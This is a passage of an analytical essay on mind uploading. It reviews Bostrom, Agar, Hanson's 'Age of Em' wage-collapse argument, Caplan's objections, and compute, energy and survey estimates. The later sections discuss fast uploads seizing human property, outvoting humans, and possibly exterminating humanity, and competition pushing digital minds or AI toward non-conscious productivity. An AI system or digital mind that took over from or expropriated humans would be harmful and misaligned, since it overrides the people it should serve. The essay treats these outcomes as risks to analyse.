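It is also hard to know whether an enhanced life would be better to live. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) argues that it could be. He defines a posthuman as a being whose health, thinking or emotional capacity greatly exceeds anything a human can reach without new technology. He imagines someone who, on their 170th birthday, feels stronger than ever, has invented new art forms, and can share thoughts that no unenhanced human could have.

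Bostrom relies on the judgement of people who already have more years or talent than most. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41 per cent were unwilling to give up any of their remaining time in exchange for excellent health, and another 28 per cent would have given up at most one month in twelve. The people who answered on the patients' behalf expected them to give up much more. Bostrom also thinks that gifted musicians are at least as eager to improve as people with little talent, which suggests that ability remains worthwhile even at the top of the human range. He bases this on personal observation, and accepts that people who cared most about music may have become gifted by practising more.

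Bostrom argues that humans can't picture the best posthuman experiences, much as young children find romantic love hard to understand. He says his argument is open to revision, since even the best available judges are not perfectly informed or rational.

Agar, the philosopher who argued against uploading because it is a gamble, thinks people value achievements they can imagine from the inside. *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014), a post about his book *Truly Human Enhancement*, gives two examples. Chess fans can read Kasparov's notes and follow his thinking, because he was once a beginner like them. They can't think like Deep Blue, and they care less about its games. Agar expects people to feel the same about runners with tiny machines in their blood, who could sprint for 15 minutes and might need a 262-mile race to challenge them. He accepts that superhumans might discover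 new pleasures, as children do when they grow up, but he thinks those pleasures have little intrinsic value for people as they are now.

The post objects that this explains what interests people, which may differ from what is good for them. It also questions whether superhuman running is so hard to imagine, since most people know what sprinting is like and can imagine doing it for longer. The same could be true of a very long life.

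Agar's test is less of a problem for faithful uploads than for heavily edited ones. An uploaded Kasparov would play like Kasparov, and his fans could follow his notes as before. A thousand copies of him, or one that had lived 300 years, are also fairly easy to imagine. If engineers rebuilt his mind to search positions like Deep Blue, his fans would still recognise that he was better at chess, but might lose interest in how he played.

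Uploaded people might also stop sharing human values. According to Bronstein's *Book review* (2010), Agar found no evidence in his earlier book *Humanity's End* that posthumans would share human values, relationships or culture. Bostrom expects them still to enjoy things like chess. Bronstein sides with Agar, remarking that few humans enjoy picking lice out of each other's hair, although chimpanzees, our close relatives, do. A faithful upload would at least start with human values, so this concern grows with the number of edits made to the upload.

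Editing also weakens Bostrom's appeal to the best judges, because an edit can change the judge's values as well as the life being judged. Sotala gives the example of an upload that relieves its stress about friends dying by making itself believe that they will always be alive. It might then see no reason to undo the change, and would truthfully report feeling better. A backup from before the edit would have the original values but no experience of the new state. Making small changes one at a time would help, since each version could understand most of what the next one reported. But even if every version approved the next change, the hundredth might have values that the first would have rejected.

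## Would uploaded people replace biological humans?

Uploads could replace biological humans by taking their jobs, outnumbering them, or gaining political control. Replacement could also happen because people chose to upload and gave up their bodies. None of these guarantees the others. Biological humans could lose every job and still own the economy, as shareholders own factories they never work in. Copies of a single volunteer could outnumber the residents of a city even if all those residents refused to be scanned.

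The most detailed case for replacement is about work, and it is mainly Hanson's. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) expanded his 1994 essay into a description of a whole society of "ems", his word for uploads.

### Copying until wages collapse

In the 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, who would have her skills but not her job, spouse or possessions. The argument then runs as follows:

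1. The lawyer agrees if she expects the copy's life to be worth living, even after the copy repays a loan for its hardware.
2. While lawyers earn more than that minimum, it is worth making another copy.
3. The extra lawyers push wages down for everyone in the profession, including biological lawyers.
4. Wages stop falling near the lowest amount that any capable upload will accept. Lawyers who need more lose their work, and many of those who remain are copies of one person.
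5. The same happens in other trades, because copies can borrow money to train for them.

Suppose an uploaded lawyer costs $10 an hour to run, loan repayments take another $2, and she wants $3 for herself. She will let herself be copied as long as contract law pays more than $15 an hour. If a second upload with the same costs will accept $1 for himself, the wage can fall to $13, and his copies will replace hers. A biological lawyer who needs $25 an hour for food and rent cannot compete with either. The result would be the same even if most uploads refused to work for so little, as long as a few were willing and did not agree to keep wages up.

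By 2016, Hanson expected almost all wages to fall to at most about four times the cost of renting the hardware once 1,000 people had been scanned and engineers had found 1,000 useful small changes to their minds. Most wages would go to 1,000 "clans", each made up of all the copies of one highly productive person. These uploads might work 12 hours of each subjective day. They would be poor, but they need not suffer hunger, illness or dirt, and they could spend their leisure in luxurious virtual worlds.

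Hanson also expects the economy to double about once a month, compared with once every 15 years today, because factories could produce workers as fast as they produce machines. He gives two reasons for this estimate. First, factories now take roughly one to three months to make as much machinery as they contain. Second, farming societies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial societies much faster than farming ones. Another jump of similar size would give a doubling time of a week to a month.

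Biological humans would earn no wages, but at first they would own nearly everything. In an economy that doubled monthly, $1,000 invested at the average return would become about $4.1 million in a year. Their share of all wealth could shrink even as they got richer. If the economy doubled every four weeks and human wealth doubled every five, humans would be about 1,350 times richer after a year but would own only about a sixth of all wealth.

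People with no savings would have no investments to grow. Hanson advises people to rely less on future wages and more on shares and property, but this is little help to those who need all their wages to live on. Without redistribution, his scenario could make most owners of these assets rich and leave many other people with no income.

### What the scenario depends on

| Assumption | What changes if it is false |
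|---|---|
| Uploads arrive well before AI can do most human work | AI takes the jobs, and few employers want uploads |
| An upload costs less to run than a human worker earns | Biological workers keep their jobs, and few copies find work |
| Engineers can make only small changes to uploaded minds | Heavily edited minds take over, and society is much less human than Hanson describes |
| Governments mostly leave copying alone | Wages can stay well above the cost of hardware |
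| Factories, power and cooling can expand very quickly | Wages may still fall, but human investments grow too slowly to make up for them |
| Uploads respect human property | Humans lose their income from capital |

The first assumption looks the weakest. In 2016 Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human-level ability when uploads arrived. AI has since advanced much faster than he expected.

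Hanson defends a weaker version in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that no single team is likely to invent AGI all at once, which would leave plenty of tasks for uploads. He thinks the scenario would remain relevant even if uploads earned only 10 per cent of the world's income. But that 10 per cent would have to come from work that AI does badly, since AI is thousands of times cheaper wherever the two can do the same job. Hanson's reasoning about wages also applies to AI, because it depends on workers being cheap to copy, not on their having been human. If biological people lose their jobs to software, most of that software will probably be AI.

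### Monthly doubling and willing slaves

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, accepts the technology for the sake of argument but disputes Hanson's economics. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, he calls monthly doubling of the economy the book's "single craziest claim". He argues that planning rules alone could prevent it, as could shortages of land or raw materials. If uploads were bad at even one essential task, everyone would have to wait for biological humans to do it. Caplan would be amazed if uploads even doubled the present growth rate.

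Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias) that people could have raised the same objection before farming or industry. He argues that obstacles delayed those changes but didn't prevent them, and that a city that removed the obstacles first might dominate the world. Caplan answers in *The Age of Em* (Bet On It) that an economy doubling monthly would have to overcome a new and larger set of obstacles every month. He puts the chance of such growth, even if uploads exist, at one in a million or less.

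Caplan makes a good point about bottlenecks. If a new power station takes three years to build, an economy that doubles every month would need nearly 70 billion times as much power by the time the station opened, because it would have doubled 36 times. Builders would have to speed up every such step. But a probability of one in a million is too low, since growth rates have already jumped more than fiftyfold twice. Growth could be far slower than Hanson predicts and still many times faster than today's.

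Their other dispute is about how uploads would live. Caplan thinks employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics with little private life, and would own them as slaves. He expects that most people would not regard uploads as human, so the law would not protect them. Hanson answers that slavery would earn owners little when free workers already earn close to subsistence. If an upload's work is worth $13 an hour and its hardware costs $12 an hour, its owner gains only $1 an hour by not paying it. He adds that pain is a poor motivator for creative work, and that today's most productive people are nothing like robots.

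Caplan objects that the research on motivation covers workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built a bomb quickly under threat of death. Hanson then reviewed the history of slavery and still found no reason to expect all uploads to be slaves. *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), a post on another blog, says that some of his historical statements are wrong.

In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson argues that because early scans would destroy the brain, the first people uploaded would either have volunteered, expecting to be treated well, or have been killed against their will. This is a reason to expect fair terms at the start, but it doesn't protect a copy that someone steals later, a danger Hanson takes seriously.

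To test how much depended on this dispute, Caplan checked claims from five random pages of the book and judged about 80 per cent of them wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson counts 12 disagreements among the 19 claims he considers fairly tested, or 63 per cent. Six of the 12 came from Caplan's belief that uploads would be robot-like, and without them the figure would be about 32 per cent. Much of Hanson's picture of upload society therefore depends on whom employers would choose to copy, for which there is no direct evidence.

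### How many uploads could there be?

AI 2027 forecast 100 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2027. At 20,000 per upload, they could run 5,000 uploads in real time if they were used for nothing else. Running 8 billion uploads, to match the number of humans, would take 1.6 million times as much capacity, or about 21 doublings.

The 21 doublings could come from more chips, better chips or more efficient software. They would take 42 years at one doubling every two years, or 63 years at one every three. If the number of chips doubled every year and efficiency doubled every two years, they would take 14 years.

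Energy limits how many of the doublings can come from building more chips. At 14 megawatts each, 8 billion uploads would use 112,000 terawatts, which is more than 5,000 times the power humanity now uses from all sources and well over half the power in the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even if uploads used all the power people use today, about 13 of the 21 doublings would have to come from using less power per upload. The remaining eight would still require building more than 25 billion H100-equivalents.

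None of this requires many volunteers, because one scan can supply any number of copies. Metaculus users have forecast the number of people scanned rather than the number of copies. Metaculus asked them for the largest number of humans that will be uploaded in any five-year period before 2100, if someone emulates a whole human brain by then. In October 2025 the median answer of 52 forecasters was 93,700, or about one in 85,000 of the people now alive.

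The Metaculus forecast is extremely uncertain. Its middle half ran from 649 people to 17 million, and an earlier Metaculus forecast had a median of about 177,000. Reaching even the October median of 93,700 would require scanning to become far cheaper. With the faster optics that engineers hope for, scanning one brain would take 16,000 microscope-years, so scanning 93,700 brains in five years would require 300 million microscopes. At $200,000 each, they would cost $60 trillion.

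AI characters may well outnumber humans long before uploads do. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) projects that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. Most would probably be virtual friends, personal secretaries and game characters. The projection combines estimates of future demand for such products with estimates of available computing power, and Shiller says the final figure could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

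Shiller counts a system as a digital mind, conscious or not, if it displays enough of five visible traits: lasting goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. Some of the analysis also weights these minds by their "degree of mindedness". Each trait scores from 1 to 3, and the degree is the square of the total divided by 225. A system that scores 2 on every trait has a total of 10 and counts as 44 per cent of a full mind, while a faithful upload would presumably score the maximum of 15 and count as 100 per cent.

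Shiller does not expect a shortage of computing to limit the number of digital characters much, because one group of chips might provide a hundred people with virtual friends. An upload needs tens of thousands of chips to itself. The projections therefore support the idea that digital characters will become common, but they provide almost no evidence of how common uploads will be.

### Would people choose to upload?

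People's willingness to upload seems to depend heavily on how close they are to death. *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, a survey built around a website with two fictional uploaded characters, reports growing support for uploading and a rising number of people who would do it if their body were dying.

Laakasuo, Sundvall and Francis (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, also cite research in which people who feared death more were more likely to approve of uploading, while religious people may be less likely to. Approving of a technology in a questionnaire is much easier than agreeing to have one's brain sliced. Some surveys also attract people who are already curious about the subject. The 298 online workers in *BPF's 2015 Attitudes About Brain Preservation Survey*, run by the Brain Preservation Foundation, knew that it was about brain preservation or cryonics when they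 chose to take part.

The people most willing to upload may not be the ones employers want. Hanson expects the first people scanned to be at the peak of their careers, and later ones to be young people who can still learn easily. But in most countries, destroying a healthy person's brain would be a serious crime even if the person had asked for it, so a legal programme would probably start with people who had already died, or with terminally ill people in places that allow assisted death.

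Cost would exclude nearly everyone at first. Scanning one brain a year would require $3.2 billion worth of microscopes. If they lasted ten years, the equipment alone would cost $320 million per person. At today's prices, running the upload for a year would cost even more than that.

Even if uploading became cheap and popular, it would not by itself reduce the biological population. About 60 million people die each year and about 130 million are born. If everyone uploaded at the end of their life, the number of uploads would grow by about 60 million a year, and there would be as many biological humans as there would have been without uploading. Biological humans would disappear by choice only if people stopped having biological children or uploaded before having them. No survey of attitudes to uploading shows that people want this.

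### Votes, property and limits on copying

Copying would break the rule of one person, one vote. In a town with 10,000 voters, a rich upload could make 10,001 copies of itself the day before an election. Hanson thinks weighting votes by running speed might work better. Two copies at half speed would then have the same influence as one at full speed, so nobody would gain by splitting. But governments would have to monitor every upload closely, and anyone who could afford faster hardware would get more votes. If biological humans counted at speed one, 8 million uploads running a thousand times faster would have as many votes as all 8 billion humans.

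If each clan had a single vote instead, a thousand clans would have only 1,000 votes, even with billions of members, and biological humans would easily outvote them. Clan members might reasonably object, since copies with different jobs and friends would soon disagree with each other. Any rule would also need public support. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey expected that within a decade of the first digital minds, about half of citizens would favour basic protection from harm for them, and about a third would favour civil rights beyond that.

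Governments could instead limit copying. Hanson accepts that strong worldwide regulation could keep wages up, but doubts it would be easy to enforce. He told Gizmodo that a country with a high minimum wage for uploads would be at a disadvantage against its rivals, and that employers would run hidden copies unless enforcement was draconian. Hiding them would be difficult on anything like current hardware, because each upload would need 20,000 chips and as much electricity as a small town. Limits would become harder to enforce as uploads became cheaper, so they would work best early on, while there were few uploads.

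Hanson would rather tax uploads and their copies than ban them, and give the money to people who lose out. He notes that this policy would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich if each copy is counted separately. He also argues that a ban would only postpone the change and make it more sudden, because computers would keep improving in the meantime. The first few people uploaded could then make more copies at once and gain a bigger lead over everyone who came later.

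Biological humans' wealth would be safe only if uploads respected it. Hanson compares biological humans to retired people, whom workers could rob but rarely do, partly because robbing them would threaten the laws that protect everyone else's property. Some uploads would also have an interest in those laws, because an upload that could no longer compete for work could run very slowly and live on its savings, and it would be as easy to rob as a biological human.

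Caplan replies that uploads would have far more time to change their minds. He calculates that if each generation of uploads had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, and thousands of subjective years passed in one calendar year, the risk would be around 40 per cent a year. A risk that high requires about 100 generations a year, because 0.995^100 is about 0.61. At a thousand times human speed and 25 subjective years to a generation, 40 generations would pass in a year and the risk would be 18 per cent. At five times human speed, about the limit for current chips, a generation would take five calendar years and the annual risk would be 0.1 per cent.

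The danger therefore comes mainly from speed. Speed would also weaken the friendships that Hanson hopes will protect humans, since a one-minute chat with a biological friend would take nearly 17 hours of a very fast upload's life. Hanson regards the scenario as broadly good, but he doesn't claim that humans would be safe. In Caplan's account of a debate between them, published by Econlib (2016), Hanson gave a 30 per cent chance that uploads would exterminate humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson commented below the article that he had meant at most 30 per cent.

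Hanson wants uploads and humans to live and do business together under the same laws, to reduce the risk of violence. He observes that short people do not rise up against tall people, because the two groups are thoroughly mixed, whereas neighbouring nations and segregated classes often fight. But in a shared democracy, mixing would make it easier for uploads to outvote humans. Separate territories, each with its own government, would prevent this, but would create the separation Hanson warns about.

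### Productive minds that enjoy nothing

Bostrom raised a worse possibility in *Superintelligence*, that competition might favour productive minds over minds that enjoy their lives, or even over conscious ones. Uploads might replace parts of themselves with specialised modules that do the same work more cheaply, until nothing conscious was left. The result could be a hugely advanced economy with nobody left to benefit from it.

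In *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accepts Hanson's account of copying and wages, but expects employers to edit their workers much more heavily than Hanson does. They could make workers incapable of daydreaming by applying the equivalent of stimulant drugs to exactly the right parts of the brain, with no body to suffer side effects. They could also remove sexual desire. An employer who controlled the reward centre of a worker's brain could make the worker want nothing except the task at hand, which Alexander considers worse than slavery.

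In the most extreme case Alexander imagines, algorithms run companies that sell only to other companies run by algorithms. Such an economy could mine, build and expand forever without making anyone better off. He sees little difference between that and a world of heavily edited uploads.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that human habits are more useful than they look. He argues that breaks make even motivated people more productive, that a wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities, and that love helps people form working relationships. He adds that Alexander, who combines a demanding medical job with a great deal of writing, is the sort of worker an upload economy would copy with few changes.

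This is a good argument about the first uploads, because nobody would know how to remove love or boredom without damaging something else, but it is less convincing over the long run. A reader commenting below Hanson's reply points out that a company would prefer an edited upload that did the same work with 10 per cent less computing. Engineers could make many such edits. After 20 of them, the upload would need only about 12 per cent of the original computing (0.9^20), and each edit would have removed something an employer did not need.

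If functionalism is right, those savings would remove consciousness only by changing how the mind was organised, which repeated cost-cutting could plausibly do. But employers who want the cheapest worker have no reason to strip down an uploaded brain when they can buy an AI. Bostrom's fear is therefore more likely to come true through AI than through uploads, and a society that kept some faithful uploads for their own sake might be partly protected from it.

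### Descendants or replacements?

Hanson calls uploads our descendants. They would remember human childhoods, speak human languages and have human temperaments. He accepts that many readers will dislike uploads' long hours and casual attitude to deleting copies, but notes that foragers might have been just as shocked by farmers, and farmers by us. He asks readers to see the upload world as its residents do before disowning them. Moravec (1994) also uses the language of inheritance in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, and loosely compares the development of robots to human evolution.

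Caplan thinks that for almost everyone, "descendants" means biological humans. He complains that Hanson says very little about how they would live in the age of uploads, even though by Hanson's account they would suddenly become fabulously rich. Hanson replies that not much would happen to them in the year or two the era might last. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's book, concludes that what we should think of his world may depend on whether we see uploads as our descendants or as alien replacements.

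Alexander objects to approving of future values merely because our ancestors would have disliked ours. A person can admit that their values come from a particular time and place and still defend them. This is reasonable, since otherwise no change could count as a loss. So someone who values friendship, curiosity and humour could see a faithful upload as an heir, but not an upload stripped down for work, even if both came from the same scan.

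Hanson's own numbers weaken the family comparison. If about 1,000 people supplied nearly all the uploads, only one in 8 million people alive today would be copied into the new population. Everyone else would be connected to it only through culture or, at best, as a distant relative. People already accept that most of the next century's inhabitants will not be their own grandchildren, but they do not normally expect those inhabitants to come from so few families.

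Being humanity's descendants would not give uploads a right to displace biological humans, either. Children usually outlive their parents, but they are not entitled to evict them. If biological humans kept their homes, their property and the ability to have children, uploads could be a new branch of humanity without replacing the old one.
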